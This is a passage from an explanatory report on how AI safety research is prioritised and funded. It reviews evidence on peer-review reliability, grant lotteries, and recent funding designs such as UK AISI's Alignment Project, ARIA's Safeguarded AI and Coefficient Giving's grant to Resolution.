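Chinese researchers took a leading part in the Singapore process, and a Chinese-led group published its own assessment in November 2026. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) consider the most pressing concerns to be criminal misuse, false or unreliable information, and risks to critical systems. They say these already cause harm, whereas researchers still understand little about what could trigger an existential catastrophe.

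Qiao and colleagues recommend quick responses to frequent harms, long-term monitoring of gradual ones, and tests and shutdown options before deployment where the damage could be irreversible. They don't conclude that catastrophic risks can wait. Their recommendations overlap with the Singapore list on evaluations, incident reporting and open-weight models. They also suggest a practical way to address urgent and speculative risks together, because the two don't always require the same kind of work.

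Priority lists also become outdated quickly. Tests of AI's ability to automate AI research got too few ratings in the IAPS survey to be ranked. A little over a year later, Casper and Mindermann listed ways to measure that automation among their priorities, because developers were already using AI for much of their safety and oversight work.

### How wide should the agenda be?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that people too often treat AI safety as a project to prevent human extinction. They think this excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public about the field, and makes people who doubt the extinction risk resist safety measures in general. They would rather treat AI safety as an extension of older safety engineering, such as work on aircraft and medicines.

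One review sorted 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, messy or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. Other groups covered deliberate attacks, poor monitoring and unsafe exploration, in which a system tries something dangerous while learning.

The review shows that safety research was much broader than the public debate about extinction. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a standard term in research on noisy data, so the search probably helped make that group the largest. As they acknowledge, they also stopped searching in November 2023 and covered few preprints and no online forums.

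The number of papers on a topic doesn't show whether it needs more money. Companies already have a commercial reason to make products that cope with messy data, because customers notice when products fail. They may have less reason to study a rare disaster whose harm would fall mostly on other people. This is the best argument for reserving some public money for extreme risks, even if most safety research concerns ordinary failures.

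The case for a wider agenda is stronger where the market doesn't protect the people harmed. A company may lose few customers if its hiring software treats a minority unfairly. The IAPS survey can't show how much such research matters, because too few people rated any of its 20 topics on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The survey's definition of importance would also have put these topics at a disadvantage, since discrimination can harm thousands of people without killing 100 or costing $10 billion.

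Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that some methods serve both purposes. For example, research on resisting attacks can protect today's products and may help with more advanced systems. Funders can support such work without settling the argument about extinction. For other research, separate budgets with separate scoring rules would probably work better than one ranking, because any single definition of severe harm would largely determine the ranking.

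### Do experts favour their own specialities?

Experts have an obvious reason to rank their own field highly, since a high ranking could bring it more money. O'Brien and colleagues made this bias possible in the IAPS survey by inviting people who had written important papers on each topic and asking respondents to rate only the topics they knew. They hoped that any bias would then be similar across topics, but they couldn't check because the survey was anonymous.

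The results offer some indirect evidence on whether experts favor their own fields. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one topic high scores on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of real opportunities, but we would also expect it if respondents favored their own fields. However, the few people who rated deep learning theory gave it low scores for importance, although they had presumably chosen it because they knew it well, so experts evidently don't always promote their own subject.

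Different people rated different topics, so a topic with harsh judges could rank below an equally useful one with generous judges. Having every expert rate a few of the same topics would help reveal these differences in harshness.

Institutions can also favour particular research areas. In an early version of the Alignment Project's agenda, UK AISI admitted that many of its alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, had co-written the 2018 paper that proposed debate. He may have known best which questions were open. AISI also promised to develop other areas in the same detail. But the emphasis is consistent with experts favouring what they know.

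Some of the same people also worked on more than one of the lists, so agreement between the lists is weaker evidence, as it was with the expert panels. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus and co-wrote the Delphi study. Ben Bucknall contributed to both and co-led *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys record each respondent's speciality and include it in the analysis. Organisers could then compare specialists' scores with those of informed outsiders. Where the scores differ, officials could ask for reasons before spending money. A difference wouldn't prove bias, because the specialists may know something the outsiders don't.

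## How reliably can reviewers pick the research worth funding?

A funder with a list of priority problems still has to choose between proposals to work on them. Most public funders ask a few specialists to score each proposal, then fund the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. This works only if the scores depend more on the proposals than on who reads them. Researchers have tested this by giving the same work to several reviewers or committees, mostly in medicine and at machine-learning conferences.

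### How much do reviewers agree?

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. The 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications and didn't agree on quality in either their scores or their written comments. The result seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed on how much a given number of weaknesses should lower the score.

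Inter-rater reliability measures agreement between reviewers as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. A value of 1 means reviewers agree completely, and a value of 0 means a proposal's score depends entirely on other things, such as who read it.

Averaging several reviewers' scores raises reliability. Suppose one reviewer's reliability is 0.2, so that 20% of the variation comes from the proposals and 80% from reviewers' individual reactions. If three people score each proposal independently, their reactions partly cancel out and the 80 shrinks to about 27. The proposals' share is now 20 ÷ (20 + 27), or 0.43. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the answer for any number of reviewers (k) and any single-reviewer reliability (r):

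reliability of the average = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten reviewers would reach 0.71, and it takes about sixteen to reach 0.8.

Real reviewers can be less reliable than this. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used scores from 412 scientists who each read three of 48 NIH proposals. It estimated that the average of three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Reliability was higher at four Norwegian funders, where *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews and found reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer. The table uses the formula to fill in figures that the two studies don't report.

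| Scores | One reviewer | Average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH proposals | 0.08 | 0.20 | 48 |
| Foundation Dam, Norway | 0.18 | 0.40 | 19 |
| The example above | 0.20 | 0.43 | 16 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.55 | 10 |

Reliability can be low even when reviewers mostly agree. Foundation Dam's reviewers agreed most closely of the four groups, typically scoring about half a point from the average on a seven-point scale. But its proposals also got very similar scores, so even small disagreements could change their order. The NIH figure has the same problem, because all 48 proposals eventually won funding, so the sample contained no hopeless ones. If the proposals are about equally good, a funder loses little by picking the wrong one.

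Training reviewers probably won't help much. When Hesselberg and colleagues corrected for each reviewer's habitual strictness or leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Subject specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more points on which experts can reasonably differ. The researchers had expected specialists to agree more. More thorough reviews reduced disagreement by about 6%.

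### When two committees judge the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

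| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

If each committee in 2021 had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, the two would have disagreed on 35.1% of all papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Careful review reduced that disagreement by only about a third, and a second committee would have replaced half the accepted papers.

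In feedback on papers that had divided the 2021 committees, 48% of responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. But some committees missed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other committee found. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so a unanimous panel can still be unreliable. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A government relying on one committee to spot ethical problems would have missed most of those the other noticed.

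Submissions grew more than fivefold between the experiments, but decisions became no less consistent. That is reassuring, though both experiments took place before ChatGPT and the recent surge in submissions and AI-written reviews. *The Review Lottery* (2026) offers an easier way to keep checking consistency. It uses ICLR's review data from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how noisy decisions are, and its simulation for 2021 closely matches the disagreement that NeurIPS measured that year.

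### Are reviewers better at spotting weak work?

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a second committee would have rejected 51% of the papers that the first accepted and accepted 15% of those it rejected. Random decisions would have given 77% and 23%, so both kinds of disagreement were about a third less common than by chance. The gap between 51% and 15% comes mostly from the low acceptance rate, so it is not good evidence that reviewers recognise bad papers more easily than good ones.

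The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 rarely agreed on the very best papers. One recommended 29 for talks or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That overlap is barely better than chance, so NeurIPS's decisions would probably become more arbitrary if it accepted far fewer papers.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with later citations. The correlation was close to zero (0.05) among 414 accepted papers and 0.22 among 680 rejected papers they traced. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This overstates how well reviewers identified poor papers, because a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale). One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

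In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a grant application deserved funding in 81–82% of weak cases but only 33–35% of the strongest. Yet their scores were further apart on the weak applications. Reviewers could agree that a proposal fell below the funding line while disagreeing about how bad it was.

The largest test covered more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for applicants' publication records, experience and institutions, so reviewers weren't just rewarding reputation. Among these funded grants, scores were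 most useful at the very top and did little to screen out work that few people cited.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, the range in which most funding decisions now fall. Grants in the top 2% produced more citations than the rest, but there was no clear difference among those ranked from 3% to 20%. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. In a pair made up of one grant with above-average citations and one with fewer, the more cited grant would have had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

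The two analyses are compatible because citations vary so much between grants that a real difference between the averages of large groups can be almost useless for choosing between two proposals. Both studies leave out proposals that the NIH rejected, so neither can show how many of those were good.

Reviewers can probably identify seriously flawed proposals, and they sometimes recognise an exceptional one. They are much worse at ranking the many decent proposals near the funding cutoff, where small differences in score decide who gets the money.

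### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 researchers at an American medical school. Each researcher reviewed 15 proposals without knowing who had written them.

Boudreau and colleagues found that a little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower. Reviewers were also harsher on work close to their own field. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and the effect of novelty was similar in size. The researchers think that experts see more faults in familiar work and misjudge ideas outside the accepted way of thinking. The pattern was inconsistent with reviewers protecting their own interests.

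The finding on closeness is stronger than the one on novelty because the researchers assigned reviewers at random but couldn't do the same with novelty. They acknowledge that highly novel proposals may really have worse prospects on average. Even so, a funder looking for a few breakthroughs may want proposals that will probably fail, if the successes are valuable enough.

If the penalty for novelty is a mistake, adding reviewers won't correct it. Suppose 20% of the variation in one reviewer's scores comes from merit, 20% from a shared prejudice against novelty, and 60% from individual reactions. Averaging scores from more reviewers shrinks only the last part.

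| Reviewers | Measured reliability | Share of variation due to merit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 49% |

With 100 reviewers, the panel would look almost perfectly reliable, yet half the variation in its scores would come from prejudice. In a simpler example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would agree with each other and both be wrong. Something similar may happen with grants. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count past papers and grants without judging the new idea.

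### Drawing lots near the funding line

If reviewers can't rank the proposals near the funding cutoff, a funder can use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject proposals that fall below a quality standard, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. The funder can also fund a few outstanding proposals without a draw. Fang and colleagues favour a lottery because it would save reviewers' time and, by their figures, reduce productivity only slightly.

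The British Academy has used partial randomisation for its Small Research Grants since 2022, partly to reduce the work for assessors and the risk of unconscious bias. The grants are worth £10,000 each and support the humanities and social sciences. Many more scholars from ethnic minorities have applied and won, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The British Academy (2025) also reports a wider range of institutions among applicants and winners, and has extended the trial to 2028. But the scheme now attracts roughly 500 more applicants a year, which could offset some of the time assessors save. The winners may be more diverse because the applicants are, so the results don't prove that the old reviewers were biased.

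A German foundation held its lottery before peer review, so reviewers had fewer proposals to read. Luebber, Krach and colleagues estimate in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that the change reduced costs. Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025). This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. One drawback is that a brilliant proposal can lose the draw before anyone reads it.

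The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme offers €50,000 to €175,000 for risky projects lasting up to two years. Its board screens anonymous applications, an international jury decides which are good enough, and a draw helps choose the winners. *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of the programme by the consultancy Technopolis, where its author, Vingre, works. Success depended less on applicants' past citations than it did for the fund's ordinary grants, and more on signs of novelty and work across disciplines. Citations to the resulting work also varied more. About a quarter of winners said their projects had missed their original aims, but most had little trouble publishing something useful.

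Vingre credits the lottery with changing what gets funded, though the programme's call for risky ideas, or its anonymous screening, probably explains much of the difference. A lottery can stop reviewers from marking down novelty at the last step, but it can't favour novel proposals over others in the same pool. It also can't help a novel proposal that reviewers have already rated below the quality threshold.

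Lotteries also help governments learn what their grants achieve. Winners and losers differ only by luck, so any later difference between them is probably due to the money. The Health Economics Research Centre at Oxford describes a study that used a New Zealand lottery this way. It followed 88 researchers for 3.8 years on average, but was too small to show whether funding increased their output. *Assessment lotteries*, a page from CoARA, a coalition that promotes better research assessment, says the effects of lotteries remain largely unknown. There is decent evidence that lotteries change who applies and wins, but very little that they lead to better research.

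### A champion or a manager

Another remedy is to let one enthusiastic reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the others dislike. Average scores can hide such disagreements, as they did in the IAPS survey of research topics. A funder looking for breakthroughs should probably prefer a divisive proposal to one that everyone finds mediocre.

Past grants can't easily show whether reviewers who champion a proposal choose well. For example, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers 227 successful applications out of 2,063. The funder had chosen them by average score, so the sample leaves out the divisive proposals that would have needed a champion to win funding.

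In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge some of its papers and accepted any paper that either committee wanted, unless the other found a fatal flaw. Only four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected for such a flaw. A grant panel could copy this by letting each reviewer champion one proposal a year and allowing colleagues to block it only for a specific error or danger. The champion should have to declare any ties to the applicant.

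A programme manager can also decide without following the scores. The manager can question applicants, avoid funding five versions of the same idea, and take responsibility for the result. The large NIH study offers a little evidence for this approach. About 1% of its grants were funded despite scores in the worse half, and these produced more citations than their scores would have predicted. These were rare exceptions, though, and managers might choose less well if they made every decision. One person's errors also don't average out. A manager should record the reasons for each choice so that a successor can check which choices succeeded.

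### What carries over to AI safety?

The NeurIPS results are the most relevant, because many safety researchers submit papers to the conference and review for it. Reviewing proposals is probably harder than reviewing papers, because the research hasn't been done yet. The exact figures from medicine may not apply, but reviewers have shown low agreement at American and Norwegian funders and in several fields, so there is little reason to expect high agreement in AI safety.

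The problem would be hard to solve by adding reviewers. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals on a narrow safety topic that only 40 people are qualified to judge. If each proposal got 16 reviews, each person would have to write 40, compared with seven or eight if each proposal got three. In practice the load would be heavier, because some of the 40 would be applicants or their close colleagues. Language models could supply extra reviews cheaply, but their reviews are too alike to replace independent ones.

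The reviewers' shared background may be a bigger problem than their number. If most of them trained in the same few laboratories, they may overlook the same weaknesses or dismiss the same unfamiliar approach. Funders could add people from neighbouring fields, such as cryptographers or statisticians. But outsiders may score proposals more generously, as Boudreau and colleagues found, so each proposal should get the same mix of outsiders and specialists.

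Boudreau and colleagues also hid applicants' names, which is difficult in a small field where reviewers may recognise a project from its description. Their finding that private interests didn't explain the scores therefore doesn't rule out favouritism or rivalry in AI safety. A lottery among proposals near the funding cutoff would prevent reviewers from picking their friends' proposals there, although they could still help friends get into the draw. It would suit small exploratory grants best. Reviewers would also need to remove projects that could make AI more dangerous before the draw, because those projects might still meet the quality standard.

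Funders could check their own reviewers by sending some proposals to a second panel, as NeurIPS did. A single safety funder would learn little from one round, since sending out a tenth of 100 proposals would give it only ten to compare. Even with 166 papers, Cortes and Lawrence could only estimate that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and 62% of the papers the first one accepted. Several funders would have to pool their results, or one would have to repeat the exercise for many years.

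## Which ways of funding safety research have been tried, and what have they shown?

Reviewers can usually spot a badly flawed proposal, but they struggle to rank the decent ones. So the research a funder gets for its money also depends on how it designs the grant, including who helps applicants and when payments can stop. Since 2023, funders of AI safety research have tried at least half a dozen designs. In their announcements, they report much more about who won the money than about what the research achieved.

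### How AISI got from 800 ideas to 60 projects

AISI has published the rules, timetable and results of the competition for its Alignment Project. The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, charities and companies. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million to researchers anywhere in the world.

UK AISI tied the call to a research agenda. *Our priority research areas* aims to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them.

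UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked applicants to begin with an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. AISI judged each expression of interest on whether the research was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it.

The planned dates below come from UK AISI's *How to apply*, and most of the numbers from UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

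| Step | Date | Applications remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest due | 10 September 2025 (planned) | More than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Shortlist | 17 September 2025 (planned) | 101 |
| Full proposals due | 15 October 2025 (planned) | Up to 101 |
| Decisions | 5–19 November 2025 (planned) | 60 |
| Public announcement | 20 February 2026 (actual) | 60, in eight countries |

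About seven in eight applicants went no further than the short form, which saved them from writing a full proposal that would probably have failed. But AISI gave itself only five working days to read the forms. With 800 applications, each member of a team of ten would have had to assess 16 a day. That may be enough time to screen out irrelevant proposals, but it isn't much for judging an unfamiliar idea from cryptography or economics.

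Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to write a full proposal, with a research sponsor helping them on the budget, the plan and the explanation of how the research would make AI safer. This help was probably most useful to newcomers, since an economist, for example, may have a useful method without knowing which safety problem it fits. Sponsoring applicants also takes a lot of staff time. If each sponsor took on five applicants, AISI would have needed about 20 sponsors.

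A sponsor might steer applicants towards what AISI already believes, or grow too fond of a proposal to judge it fairly. Under the rules, a panel independent of the sponsors makes the final assessment. This guards against favouritism but does less to prevent steering, because an applicant who wants the money has good reason to take the sponsor's advice.

The winners include people from outside the usual safety laboratories. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method that could make it easier to predict which solution a model reaches. Their subject is close to one that ranked second to last in the IAPS survey of experts, so AISI is evidently backing areas that others underrate, as it said it would.

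### What happened to the second round?

Ministers announced the grants at an international summit in India, three months after the last planned decision date. AISI may have told the winners earlier, so the decisions themselves were not necessarily that late.

The second round departed more clearly from the plan. In February, UK AISI said that applications would open in the summer of 2026. *The Alignment Project* website later said, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

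The first round may have used up the money. The February announcement gives £27 million as the total available for alignment research, but the website says the first round awarded more than that. If the website is right, the average grant was about £450,000 and the original fund had little left for a second round. If the announcement is right, some of the money may still be unspent. AISI could clear this up by publishing the amount of each grant.

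The change matters most to the 41 shortlisted applicants who didn't win, because they had spent weeks improving their proposals and had reason to expect another chance within months. Universities need time to recruit researchers, so a fund that opens unpredictably tends to favour people who already have a team.

### What does each design require a funder to know?

AISI knew which problems it cared about and had staff who could improve a rough proposal. Other designs suit funders with different knowledge.

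| Design | Example award | What the funder needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Open call with research sponsors | £50,000 to £1 million | Which problems matter and how to improve a proposal |
| Small open grants | Up to £200,000 | That a broad area needs more ideas |
| Programme run by a technical director | £18 million (cancelled) | Which technical approach is promising |
| Joint call on one problem | Up to $1 million | That others are neglecting the problem |
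| Large grant to one organisation | $160 million | Which team to trust |
| Computing credits | Up to $50,000 | That computing power is what researchers lack |
| Prize | Fixed in advance | How to recognise a solution |

Small open grants require the least knowledge from the funder. UK AISI's first grant scheme paid for research on protecting hospitals, courts, transport and other systems that are starting to depend on AI. *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that the scheme received over 300 applications and made 20 awards of up to £200,000, so the awards totalled at most £4 million. More than 150 outside reviewers helped draw up a shortlist of 82, which an expert panel assessed before AISI made the final choice.

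The 20 projects range from AI risk training for union workers to the privacy risks of AI in wearable devices. That breadth makes sense when nobody knows which harms will be serious. But one small study on each subject can't show which subject deserves more money, so a scheme like this is useful only if the funder follows up the promising studies.

UK AISI's Challenge Fund offers grants of a similar size but adds a research sponsor. It also asks for research that wouldn't happen without the money, according to AISI's *Grants* page. This is a sensible test, though applicants can easily claim to pass it. A funder could check by asking unsuccessful applicants a year later whether they did the research anyway.

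A funder that can't assess many proposals can rely on other people's knowledge of researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has limited capacity for evaluation. This saves a lot of reading but excludes good researchers whom none of the experts has met.

### A director who cancelled his own programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, gives each programme's director much more power. The director chooses a technical approach and commissions teams to pursue it. David Dalrymple designed the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme around mathematical guarantees. The idea was to describe the relevant part of the world in a mathematical model, define "safe" in that model, and have AI produce a proof that a system meets the definition.

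The programme originally had three parts. One would build the mathematical tools, a second would develop AI that could use them, and a third would try the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. For the second part, ARIA planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant, with applications due on 1 October 2025.

ARIA cancelled that competition shortly before it was due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by the testing organisation METR showed the same. He now thought general-purpose models would soon be able to do much of what the £18 million team was supposed to develop. He also thought ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't simply stop, and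 the chief executive agreed.

Few public funders would give up a flagship grant so quickly, but going ahead with it would have meant paying a new team to compete with companies that had far more computing power. Dalrymple's forecast still looks good a year later, since nearly half of the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proofs that a computer can check.

The decision still had drawbacks. ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals, and other applicants may have been about to submit theirs. Because ARIA never awarded the grant, nobody will find out what an independent team would have learned about making such AI safe, even if companies make it capable.

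Safeguarded AI then changed course again, dropping its planned second phase of work on physical systems and shifting its focus to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish as scheduled. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, his colleague Nora Ammann took over as director, and ARIA published a revised plan in May 2026.

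The newest grants in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme go to teams that build important software and prove key facts about its security. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they produce, according to the programme's current page. ARIA therefore doesn't have to rely entirely on grantees' accounts of their own work. A correct mathematical proof can still rest on a bad assumption about how attackers behave, and the attacking team might find that kind of mistake.

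Giving one director so much power works well if the director has good judgement and admits mistakes, but it also makes that person's errors more damaging. ARIA reduced this risk by splitting the programme into stages and stating its assumptions clearly enough to notice when one failed. Other funders could take both steps without giving a director as much power.

### Several funders, one problem

In June 2026, five organisations announced a joint funding call for research on safety when many AI agents interact. They were Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (a charity that funds research) and Google's charitable arm. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) put the total at up to $10 million.

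Agents that are safe individually may behave badly as a group. For example, two shopping agents built by different companies might learn to keep prices high without anybody telling them to. Researchers need realistic simulated markets to study this, but each company has little reason to pay for a test environment that its rivals would also use.

A joint call lets several funders share the work of reviewing applications and lets applicants fill in a single form. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers grants of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for larger projects. At those maximums, $10 million would pay for 33 exploratory projects or ten larger ones.

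The funders also ask why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem without help. Dalrymple's team would have benefited from asking a similar question earlier, but it is hard to answer reliably because it requires forecasting what companies will do over the next two years.

The three recent papers that inspired the call came from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, all of which are funding it. These funders may well have identified the right problem, but the competition scores proposals on how well they fit the agenda, so an applicant who thinks the whole approach is mistaken has little chance. The funders planned to choose winners in autumn 2026, and projects last one or two years, so most results won't arrive before late 2027.

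### $160 million for one organisation

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has gone furthest in backing a team rather than a project. In 2026 it awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published by Coefficient Giving, describes this as the funder's largest AI safety grant. The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's entire fund, which was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate quoted for OpenAI's contribution.

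Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. AISI's timetable allowed 14 to 16 weeks from launch to decision for grants of up to £1 million. An open competition takes longer partly because the funder may not know the applicants, whereas Coefficient Giving was dealing with a well-known researcher.

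Resolution will receive a base of $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. These conditions keep money from going unused if the organisation grows slowly, but neither depends on the quality of the research, so Resolution could qualify for more money without making any progress on alignment. A funder that wanted to limit that risk could also tie some of the money to an outside review of the research.

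There is a reasonable argument for such a large grant. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that safety work inside AI companies tends to use a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that independent organisations may find others. He used to think most of the work he cared about belonged inside a company, but now calls that "a bad take". An independent group needs plenty of money to compete with companies for staff. Coefficient Giving adds that organisations take time to grow, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

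The $160 million could instead be spread across about 265 grants of the Alignment Project's average size. But AISI shortlisted only 101 of more than 800 applications, so it's far from certain that a funder could find 265 good projects. Resolution plans to pursue several lines of research and give some of its money to outside researchers, which spreads the scientific risk a little but not the risk of bad management, since one group of leaders would still choose most of the work.

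A government would struggle to copy this design. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Taxpayers would reasonably expect more checks, and rival applicants would ask why they hadn't been able to compete.

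Governments need to know what private funders are doing. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an unofficial digest based partly on guesses, puts the 2025 figure at about $400 million, so the exact amount is uncertain. A public fund of £27 million is small compared with either figure, and will probably do more good by supporting work that private donors avoid than by adding slightly to what they already support.

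### Free computing and prizes

Some researchers have an idea and the staff to test it but can't afford the computing power. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One suggested topic is whether safeguards can survive when someone retrains a model to remove them. The company also says that negative results can help establish the limits of such safeguards.

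The credits work only on Tinker, Thinking Machines' own service for training models, which limits the models and methods researchers can study. The credits probably cost the company less than their stated value, and they introduce researchers to a product they may later pay for. Credits also can't pay a salary, so they suit a laboratory that already has funding better than somebody trying to enter the field. The Alignment Project avoids this problem by offering both cash and computing credits.

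Prizes would pay only after somebody succeeds, whereas funders usually pay before the work is done. Suppose a health ministry offered £2 million for a version of Dosecheck, the imaginary medical safeguard, that cut dangerous answers below 1% while still answering 95% of the questions it should. The ministry wouldn't need to guess which team would win, but it would need a good secret test, because teams would otherwise build a system that passed the test and failed with real patients. Small teams would also have to pay for their work in advance.

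Prizes are better suited to problems with a checkable answer, such as breaking a safeguard or proving a theorem. They would be a poor way to fund early research on deception in AI, because researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like.

### America starts again

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, ran one of the earlier public programmes. With Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a related foundation, it planned to spend $20 million over two years on *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5 million. The first awards totalled $10.9 million across 11 projects, according to ExecutiveGov.

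NSF's rules tried to exclude work that would improve safety only by making AI more accurate in general. This was a good precaution against confusing safety with capability, a problem that Ren and colleagues documented the following year. Larger projects also had to include experiments on a real system that uses machine learning, or NSF would return the proposal without review.

NSF said in advance that its programme would count as a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why a system is safe to use in unpredictable conditions and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. Few funders define success so clearly, but NSF set no date or numerical target. Even if developers met the test, it would be hard to tell how much the programme had contributed.

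The programme is closed to applicants, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page lists it as archived. Larger grants could last up to four years, so some of the research may run until 2028.

NSF has since helped create a different programme with DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to NSF's *AI Forge* page, the programme will support work on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, in collaboration with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The older programme excluded research on protecting AI from attackers, but the new one includes it because its main purpose is national security.

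The organisers have also changed how they learn what researchers can do. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* asks each university for one response, authorised by a senior official. The answers will shape a call for abstracts, followed by a day when researchers pitch their ideas. This should help the agencies see where expertise exists, but a junior researcher with an unusual idea may have trouble getting it into the university's single response. NSF said a non-profit would run the programme's forum from summer 2026, so it is too new to judge by its research.

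### Should companies pay for public research?

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. At the average grant size, that would pay for about 12 projects. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives an amount only for OpenAI.

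Mia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said that the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches. Companies can offer computing power and knowledge of how current models work, and it seems fair for them to help pay for research on the risks their products create.

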